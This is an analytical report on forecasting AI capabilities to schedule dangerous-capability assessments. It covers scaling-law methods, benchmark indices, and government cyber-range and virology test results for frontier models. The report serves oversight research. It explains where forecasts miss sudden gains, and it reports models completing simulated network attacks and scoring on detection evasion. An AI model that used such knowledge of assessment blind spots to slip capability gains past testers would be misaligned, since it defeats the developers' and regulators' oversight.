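On a question with four options, a model always answers correctly if it gives the correct option more than 50% of the probability, and always answers wrongly if it gives that option less than 25%. Between those levels, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

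The drop at the final step is partly due to how the study measures predictability. Suppose the smallest 90% of models get a question wrong and the largest 10% get it right. Compute then perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but its rank correlation with the result is only about 0.52, because a right-or-wrong result can take only two values. This doesn't explain the earlier fall from 90% to 40%, since the quantities before and after that step are continuous.

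Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't simply average out over a benchmark, because moving probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them is competing with the right answer. Some of the noise must cancel, because Bhagia and colleagues forecast average MMLU scores to within a point. But a change shared across many questions would not, so if a larger model starts to favour plausible misconceptions on them, its average score can stall while its knowledge improves.

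### Whether this applies to hazardous tasks

Some tests for dangerous capabilities, especially the quick early quizzes, are multiple-choice. The problem applies directly to these tests and could falsely reassure a developer, because a model might gain hazardous knowledge between two rounds without getting more questions right. The developer could guard against this by recording the probability of every option as well as the score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately for each question. This is promising because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but the probability of the wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude for any given probability of the right one.

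Most tests more directly related to harm, such as writing an exploit or planning an experiment, have no list of answers to choose from. If a model picks its words at random according to its own probabilities, its chance of success is the total probability of all the working answers it could write. How it divides the remaining probability among failures doesn't affect that chance, so these tests avoid the problem in its original form. The problem can return in longer tasks, where some mistakes are easy to repair and others end the attempt.

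Open-ended tasks also lack the smooth early measurement that makes multiple-choice tests easier to study. For example, nobody can list every working exploit and add up the probabilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that forecasts based on task loss need a fixed set of answers. It adds that researchers had not tried the earlier forecasting methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Those tasks are probably closer to expert hazardous work than most of the benchmarks in these studies.

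### Curves with bends

If simple curves fail because scores change direction or speed up, a more flexible curve might do better. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a power law that can bend. With one bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is compute, data or model size. The constant a is the error that remains however large x becomes, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets how fast the error falls at first. Well below the bend at d, the last factor is close to one, so it has almost no effect. Well above it, the factor approaches (x/d)^(−c₁), so the error falls at the combined rate c₀ + c₁. A smaller f makes the bend sharper. Setting c₀ to zero gives a flat stretch of random guessing before the improvement begins. Each additional factor adds another bend.

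Caballero and colleagues compared their formula, a bent curve, with four simpler ones on 20 sets of language results, using each to forecast the performance of models trained on more data. Their formula was the most accurate on 75% of the sets, compared with only 10% for the next best formula. Half of the sets measured loss, and it was the most accurate on seven of the ten that measured benchmark scores. The gain over an ordinary power law could be large. On one date-reasoning task, the typical error was about 3.2% with the power law and 0.3% with their formula, although another simple formula reached 0.5%.

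A curve with bends still can't predict a sharp bend that lies well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues show this with small networks that learned to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 training runs at each data size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. The formula forecast the rest of the curve accurately only if the fit included networks trained on at least 720 examples, well past the bend. In a simulation without noise, it still needed data from 415 examples, almost exactly where the bend was. A developer could therefore use this method to predict how a new capability will grow once it has appeared, but not its sudden appearance.

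The formula may also need more data than a developer has. With one bend, it has six constants, so fitting it takes at least six models. If each model used 4x the compute of the one before, the largest would use about 1,000x as much as the smallest, and the training recipe would probably have changed along the way. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, and Caballero and colleagues found that fitting the seven smaller ones was enough to forecast the largest on some tasks, but that many other tasks would need considerably more models.

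### Learned predictors

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network instead of a formula. The network was trained on 144 earlier runs, which used models from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of training text. From the first fifth of a new run, it predicts accuracy for the rest. The prediction for the end of the run is at five times the compute used in that first fifth, a little more than a 4x assessment interval.

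The network's average error was 44% lower than an S-shaped curve's, even though the researchers gave the curve the model's true future loss. About 90% of the gain came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that used the run's earlier scores. The losses on individual tokens accounted for the other 10%, and the average loss added nothing useful to the earlier scores. This is a problem for a schedule that relies on average loss, but it seems easy to fix because a developer can save a model's scores during training.

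In this comparison, a curve with one bend beat the S-shaped curve on only four of ten main benchmarks. Both curves had about four times their usual error on models with unfamiliar training data, sizes and designs. The learned predictor did better on those models and on 13 tasks left out of its training. Its uncertainty estimates were also useful, since the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

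Small prediction errors are less impressive when scores vary little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve and 2.0 for the learned predictor. The study covers only tasks in which the model picks from fixed answers. To build a similar predictor for cyberattacks, a developer would need many training runs in which models had already become capable of carrying them out, and those runs don't exist for a new danger.

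### Averages over many tasks

Gadre and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion than Lourie and colleagues from the same 46 tasks, mainly because they forecast an average. They fitted their formula to small models and used it to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with about 20 times as much compute as all the small ones together. The table gives the gap between forecast and result as a percentage of the model's actual error rate. For example, if a model gets 40% of questions wrong, an 80% gap means the forecast was off by 32 percentage points.

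| Training text | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

Averages are more predictable because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. If the errors were independent, averaging 17 tasks would make them about four times smaller, reducing the table's single-task average of about 27% to around 6%. The actual results were much better, which may be partly due to luck. When the researchers left the largest of the small models out of the fit between loss and error rate, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Even so, the average of all 46 tasks was predictable to within 3%, although 28 of them had irregular curves individually.

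This supports using broad averages to track general progress, including effective compute, but it helps much less with a specific hazard. Suppose a developer averages 17 tasks and the success rate on one of them, breaking into a network, jumps from 10% to 60%. The average rises by less than three points, so a forecast of it could be almost exactly right and give no warning of the jump.

A developer could instead average scores on many tasks within one hazard, such as 50 computer intrusion exercises, to reduce the noise from individual exercises. But the exercises probably depend on some of the same skills, so their forecast errors may all go in the same direction, as when the OLMo 2 models learned to answer with letters and improved on every exam at once. The average can also hide a critical gain, because a model that can do everything in an attack except escape detection might add only a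 point or two to its average by learning that last step, even though the whole attack would then be possible.

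## Comparing models from different developers

Most of the experiments so far kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the scale. Between generations, developers also revise the data, the network design and the post-training, so a developer's next model may differ from its last one almost as much as from a competitor's. Studies that pool released models from many developers better reflect this practice.

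Training compute alone can be a misleading guide to capability when developers train their models differently. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compiles test scores and compute estimates for dozens of open models. In its data, Qwen1.5-14B and Falcon-180B both answer between 69% and 70% of MMLU questions correctly, but Falcon-180B used 11 times as much training compute.

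Averages over many tests are easier to predict. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports an average error of six percentage points when forecasting aggregate scores over a tenfold increase in compute with an S-shaped curve. That is about three times the average error in the single-recipe forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues, which covered a slightly smaller increase in compute. The Epoch AI paper also estimated that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10^25 operations, with a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10^26. These compute figures differ by a factor of about eight, so the uncertainty spans one and a half 4x intervals, even for an average over more than 200 tests.

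### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

Ruan and colleagues tried to get around the differences between training recipes by predicting a model's performance on hard tasks from its scores on easier ones. They call the result an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of a series trained at increasing scales for the purpose.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" starts with the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, which cover skills such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest, so a few numbers can summarise all eight scores. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum,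 roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives extra weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%.

The next step relates these factors to compute within each family:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

S is a model's score on one factor, and C is its training compute. Each model family has its own constants θ, which sets how fast the score rises with compute, and ν, which sets the starting level. In families with a consistent recipe, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first factor.

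The last step predicts the success rate p on a harder task from the three factors:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Here the constants are the same for every family. The method therefore assumes that recipes differ in how much compute a model needs to reach a given level of general ability, but that two models with the same general abilities will do equally well on the harder task.

Ruan and colleagues express the result as the training compute a Llama 2 model would need to perform equally well on the task. This is a form of effective compute based on test scores instead of loss. The amount depends on the task, so one model can be equivalent to 3x the compute on programming and 1.5x on general knowledge.

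To test the method, they fitted it to weaker models and forecast the scores of stronger ones. Four of the tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The other two, AgentBench and AgentBoard, are collections of tasks in which a model must act over many rounds. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the fitted curves, shows the most that a 4x increase in Llama 2-equivalent compute could add to the score.

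| Task | Error, using the factors | Error, using compute alone | Largest gain from a 4x increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 | 34 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 | 68 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 | 32 |
| AgentBench | 1.5 | Compute unknown | 15 |
| AgentBoard | 6 | Compute unknown | 14 |

The factors gave much better forecasts than compute did. The agent results are especially encouraging because acting over many rounds is closer to a hazardous task than answering exam questions is. But the hidden models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, so these two errors are based on only three results.

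The last column matters more for an assessment schedule. The subtraction curve is smooth, and Ruan and colleagues could forecast it moderately well, but a model's score can still rise from 16% to 84% within one 4x interval. The agent curves are flatter, perhaps partly because each score averages different tasks.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released over the next few months. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, even for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They were less accurate for a task that involved writing words in a phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of the standard benchmarks covers that skill. Forecasts could also be less accurate for a hazard that depends on an equally unusual skill, such as practical laboratory technique.

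The main limitation for a developer is that the forecast requires the new model's own benchmark scores. To forecast before training, the developer would first have to predict the three factors from compute, which requires θ and ν for a recipe it may never have used. The method is easier to apply during a run. A developer could often run the cheap benchmarks on a partly trained model and use the results to decide when an expensive cyberattack test is due.

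### Equal compute, different abilities

Changing the training data can change one ability much more than compute would suggest. Meta made Code Llama by continuing to train Llama 2 models, mainly on code. Ruan and colleagues estimate that this raised the total compute of the 7-billion-parameter version by only 26%. Its score on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, rose from 13% to 34%, while its MMLU score fell from 44% to 31%. An average of the two scores would have shown a gain of only about four points. The added compute was too small to trigger a new assessment under any of the compute thresholds, even OpenAI's 2x.

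Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, tested the effect of data more directly. They trained two series of models with the same network design and text sources but different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Ge and colleagues concluded that no single formula can predict task scores from compute across different training data.

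Open models from different developers can have the same average loss on a set of test questions and answers but quite different scores. One solution is to count some tokens more than others. A small language model gives each token a weight, and researchers adjust the weights until the weighted loss predicts the known scores of existing models. For reasoning tasks, the largest weights go to tokens that a model can predict only by working through the preceding text, such as the result of a sequence of swaps.

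They fitted the weights to smaller models and forecast the scores of larger ones, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B. The table compares the typical errors of these forecasts, in percentage points, with those of two simpler methods.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Average loss on all tokens | Loss on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 27 | 31 |
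| HellaSwag | 7 | 6 | 18 |

The last column is the task loss that Meta used in its accurate forecast for Llama 3. It worked well within Meta's own models, but across developers it was the least accurate of the three methods. A forecasting method with a good record could therefore stop working when a developer changes its data substantially between generations.

The weighted loss is promising for hazardous tasks because a developer could compute it throughout training from a fixed set of text (Ge and colleagues used only 550 examples). But like other learned predictors, it needs many models that have already shown the capability to different degrees.

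### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Most of these studies measured ordinary skills, but in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) included a benchmark for hazardous ones. This was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose questions test knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They wanted to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, since a developer could present better scores on those as progress on safety.

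Like Ruan and colleagues, they used principal component analysis to calculate a general ability score for 26 chat models. They ranked the models by general ability, by training compute (which they knew or could estimate for 21) and by each WMDP score, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
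|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The paper reports these correlations as negative because it gives models with more hazardous knowledge a lower safety score. The correlations are strong. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

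This is the most direct support so far for using compute as a guide to hazardous capability. Models trained with more compute know more about dangerous subjects, even when they come from different developers. But the benchmark measures knowledge, and a model can answer questions about computer security without being able to break into a network. The high correlations also come from comparing models with very different amounts of training compute. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and by Ruan and colleagues' estimates Llama 3 70B used nearly 900 times as much compute, a range of almost five 4x steps.

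### Why a high correlation can hide a large jump

A correlation across a wide range of models measures how well compute separates weak models from strong ones. But an assessment schedule depends on the difference between two neighbouring models, which can be much less predictable.

Suppose that many models are spread evenly over five 4x steps in compute, that their scores on a hazardous task have a standard deviation of 12 points, and that the correlation between score and the logarithm of compute is 0.9. Each 4x step then adds about 7.5 points on average, but individual models typically fall about 5 points above or below the trend because of differences in data and methods. The gain from one model to the next includes both models' deviations, which together typically amount to about 7.4 points.

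The expected gain is therefore about as large as its typical error. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the next model has about a one-in-six chance of scoring no better than the last, and the same chance of gaining more than 15 points, twice the expected amount. Among models within a single 4x step, the correlation would be only about 0.4. These figures would be better for a developer that kept its recipe fixed, because its models would deviate from the trend in similar ways.

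Rank correlations, which Ren and colleagues used, also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If five models, ordered from least to most training compute, score 26, 27, 28, 70 and 71, the rank correlation between compute and score is a perfect 1, despite the 42-point jump.

Ge and colleagues' results include a large deviation. From Qwen1.5-32B to Qwen1.5-72B, compute grew by about 1.7x and the MMLU score rose from 74% to 77%, but the BIG-Bench Hard score fell from 67% to 59%. On the same test, the chat versions improved from 69% to 72%. The larger pretrained model had probably not lost any reasoning ability, and the test had failed to bring it out. If this had been a dangerous capability test, the developer would have seen an apparent decline, followed by a gain of 13 points when it fine-tuned the model for chat.

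### A forecast for the start of 2026

All of these tests except Ruan and colleagues' check on later models held back scores that already existed. A forecast about models that don't exist yet is harder to tune to the answer, even by accident. In February 2025, a group of researchers published such a forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real software problems. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026, simple agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of the problems and the best agents 87%.

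Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is a reasonable comparison for both figures. Anthropic reported a score of about 81%, and the model scored about 74% on the benchmark's leaderboard for a minimal agent that can only type commands.

| Type of agent | Forecast for start of 2026 | Actual score | When agents passed the forecast level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | About 74% | May 2025 or earlier |
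| Best | 87% | About 81% | April 2026 |

The forecast for simple agents was 20 points too low. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, already scored about 65% with the minimal agent, so models passed the forecast level at least seven months early. If effective compute grows 9x a year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, it grows about 3.6x in seven months. The error is therefore nearly a full 4x assessment interval, and it is dangerous because models reached the level earlier than forecast. The forecast for the best agents was six points too high. Claude Mythos Preview passed the forecast level of 87% in April 2026, about three months late, which corresponds to about 1.7x growth in effective compute.

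The two errors have partly the same cause. The researchers expected better elicitation to add 33 points, but it added only about seven, because newer models did well without much help. They had warned that their forecast might be too low because their method left out recent gains from letting models do more computation while answering.

The forecast also covered a longer period than an assessment schedule requires, since at 9x a year effective compute grows about sevenfold between February and the following January. Even so, the benchmark was well known and agents were already succeeding on it, and the forecast missed by several months in one direction and a few in the other.

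### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a few generations of models. Early ones score near zero and later ones near 100%, and in both cases the scores stop showing how far apart the models are. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to follow progress for longer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

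score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (not compute, as in the earlier formulas), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A score of 60% on a hard benchmark indicates higher capability than 60% on an easy one. The researchers fitted all these values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

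The fit uses no information about dates or compute, but the most capable models still improved at a fairly steady 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The public index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so 0.55 units is about 13 points on the public index. That is close to Epoch AI's more recent estimate of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

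In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169. At the usual pace, five points is about four months of progress. If effective compute also grows 9x a year, five points corresponds to about a 2.2x increase in effective compute, and a full 4x interval to about nine points. This conversion is rough because it assumes that both trends are steady and apply to the same models.

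There is good evidence that the index measures something general. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the index and a measure built from a different set of benchmarks, across 118 model versions. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate). Individual benchmarks with enough data typically explained about 62%.

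A single index score can't show what a particular model is unusually good at. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results include clear examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google DeepMind into images. If cyberattack skill depends heavily on coding, two models with the same index score could pose quite different cyber risks.

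The index also covers only the areas its benchmarks measure, which *Frontier Lag* lists as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Training on a narrow body of hazardous material might barely change a model's index score. Similarly, extra training on code improved Code Llama's programming much more than its average score.

A developer could still use the index to decide when to test, such as by running an assessment after every nine-point gain as well as after every 4x increase in compute. This would catch some improvements in method that a count of operations misses. For a specific hazard, the developer could build a separate index from tests of that hazard alone, such as computer intrusion exercises of varying difficulty. The difficulty estimates would be least reliable for the hardest exercises. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the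 newest benchmarks, because most of the models tested on them scored near the bottom of the curve. A developer relying on such an overestimate would expect a capability later than it arrives.

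## Hazardous-task results across successive frontier models

Two organisations have given similar hazardous tasks to successive leading models for several years. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, uses cyberattack tasks, and METR uses long tasks that a model has to complete on its own. Their results show how much performance changes from one model to the next.

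Results from successive frontier models seldom show how much performance on hazardous tasks changes with each 4x increase in training compute, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. Testers therefore plot scores against release dates. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, in which effective compute grows 9x a year, allows a rough conversion from time to compute. At that pace, a 4x increase takes about seven and a half months, and two models released two months apart differ by only about 1.4x. The true difference could be much larger if the second model came from an unusually big training run.

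### A small, weakly defended network

The institute tests cyber skills with narrow tasks that each need only a few techniques, and with cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. On a range, a model has to plan an attack and carry out a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and starts with the intruder already inside the network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

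*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the cyber range The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. None completed The Last Ones. The first model to do so was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

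Average progress rose from 50% to 69% of the steps, while the full success rate rose from 0% to 30%. These two increases are reasonably consistent with each other. If a model has the same chance of failing at every step and stops at its first failure, an average of 16 steps implies that it finishes about 22% of the time, and an average of 22 steps implies 46%. Both models finished less often than this, probably because a few steps are much harder than the others, but the calculated rise of 24 points is fairly close to the actual rise of 30. A tester who knew in advance that the next model would average 22 steps could have made a fair guess at how much its full success rate would rise.

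Opus 4.6 may also have been closer to finishing than its score suggests, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of failing ten times in a row.

Progress on the early steps does not reliably predict progress on the later ones. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. According to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. A developer would need to know which, because fixing one missing skill could let the model complete many further steps at once.

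Something like this may have happened on the institute's industrial range, Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The institute later received a newer checkpoint (a saved copy from further along in development) of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Two equally good models could easily differ by three successes out of ten on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A chart with one point per model release would miss this improvement.

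### Two similar jumps in one month

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came out in April 2026 and became the second model to complete The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its success rate as 2 in 10, and the institute later reported 3 in 10. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level narrow tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are about equal on a range of cyber benchmarks.

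The AI Security Institute counts these among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen since testing began. Two companies made similar jumps at almost the same time, so a lucky training run probably doesn't explain them. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks, although a model has little room to improve on a test it nearly always passes.

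No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them in the institute's first report on it. With effective compute growing 9x a year, that is an average gain of about 46 percentage points for every 4x increase. Compute alone probably accounts for less than this, since the institute also gave later models larger token budgets. Even a much smaller gain would leave few assessments between the first successes and reliable performance.

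### A hardened network

After April the institute built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had deliberately left a route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that in Zero Energy the model had to find one that nobody had planted.

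The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the typical time and cost:

| Model | Successes in completed attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
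| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest success by GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours and cost about $50.

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real company. Automated security controls were running, but no security staff were watching for intruders. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is normal for a test of capability but means the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began with a foothold in the network. These conditions make the result weaker evidence about real companies, but they don't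 obviously favour one of the three models over another.

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is hard to explain as one small step along a steady trend. Assuming GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 22%, and GPT-6 Astra's could be as low as 76%. If a model fails at a constant rate as it works, going from 22% to 76% requires a failure rate about 5.5 times lower. If each 4x increase in compute halves the failure rate, that reduction takes about 30 times more compute.

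GPT-6 Astra may have had that much more effective compute, or it may have gained an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. The institute's observations somewhat support the second explanation. Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before. But Thesis9 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, in which case the real gap is smaller than the gap in scores.

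Tests of separate skills show a much smaller difference between the same two models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports these average success rates in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Small gains on the steps of a task can produce a large gain on the whole task. If an attack needs ten steps and a model succeeds at each 85% of the time, it completes the attack in about 20% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. A developer who measured only the separate skills could therefore have seen GPT-6 Astra as a modest improvement.

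The flat score for avoiding detection matters too, because Zero Energy had no staff looking for intruders. Against active defenders, this skill might decide whether an attack succeeds, and GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. "Hardened" probably meant different things in Irregular's tests and in Zero Energy, so a developer can't combine the two results into a single trend.

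Once a model succeeds every time, the success rate can't show any further improvement, but time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost less than half as much.

### What testers and developers expected

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and intended it to stay difficult for some time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the tests. The institute had more data on this kind of task than almost anyone else, but according to Thesis9, it has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year.

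OpenAI had some notice from testing a model it had already trained. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had done so well in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the institute considers its own results consistent with that rating.

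OpenAI's models reached the High level first, and the company noticed signs of the Critical level before releasing Astra, which is the order an assessment schedule relies on. This is evidence against the worst version of Barnett and Thiergart's objection, in which the warning and the danger appear together. But only one generation separated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, from a model that might be Critical. Without compute figures for the two models, outsiders can't say whether the buffer was closer to 2x or 20x.

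Public forecasts of a model's score on hazardous tasks, made before its training run, are hard to find. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 covered short programming problems, and Anthropic intended its own pre-training forecasts for its executives and board. If developers have made accurate forecasts of hazardous-task scores, these would be among the most useful evidence they could publish for timing assessments by training compute.

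### Virology

Experts have also been slow to anticipate progress in biology. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, contains 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists.

Each question has a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a list has six statements and mistakes on them are independent, a score of 22% corresponds to judging about 78% of individual statements correctly, and a score of 44% to about 87%. A steady improvement in knowledge can therefore look much larger in the final score, as it can in a task that requires a chain of steps.

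The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on this test. Most expected this after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), but o3 already matched such a team when the researchers made the comparison. If training compute grows 9x a year, an error of five years spans nearly eight 4x intervals. However, the experts had misjudged how good models already were, and regular assessments can correct that kind of mistake even when nobody can forecast the next gain. The test also covers only advice, so a correct answer about a failed experiment doesn't show that a novice could carry out the experiment with the model's help.

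### Time horizons for software and cyber tasks

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time people need to complete software tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Across frontier models, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR tests mostly ordinary software tasks, but a model that can work alone for days could also carry out longer harmful projects.

The AI Security Institute has applied the same method to its narrow cyber tasks, using a stricter 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both scored well above the new trend. *AI Task Length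 Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent study, combines five sets of tasks, from single commands that take seconds to challenges that take hours, and finds a doubling time of about five months.

The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The individual horizons are less certain, especially for the newest models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can show roughly how short its horizon could be but reveal little about how long it could be. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

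The institute calculates from METR's data that the software horizon at 80% success has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Mythos Preview is included. METR had earlier judged, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, that training models specifically to act as agents would probably speed up the trend but might instead give a single boost that soon ran out.

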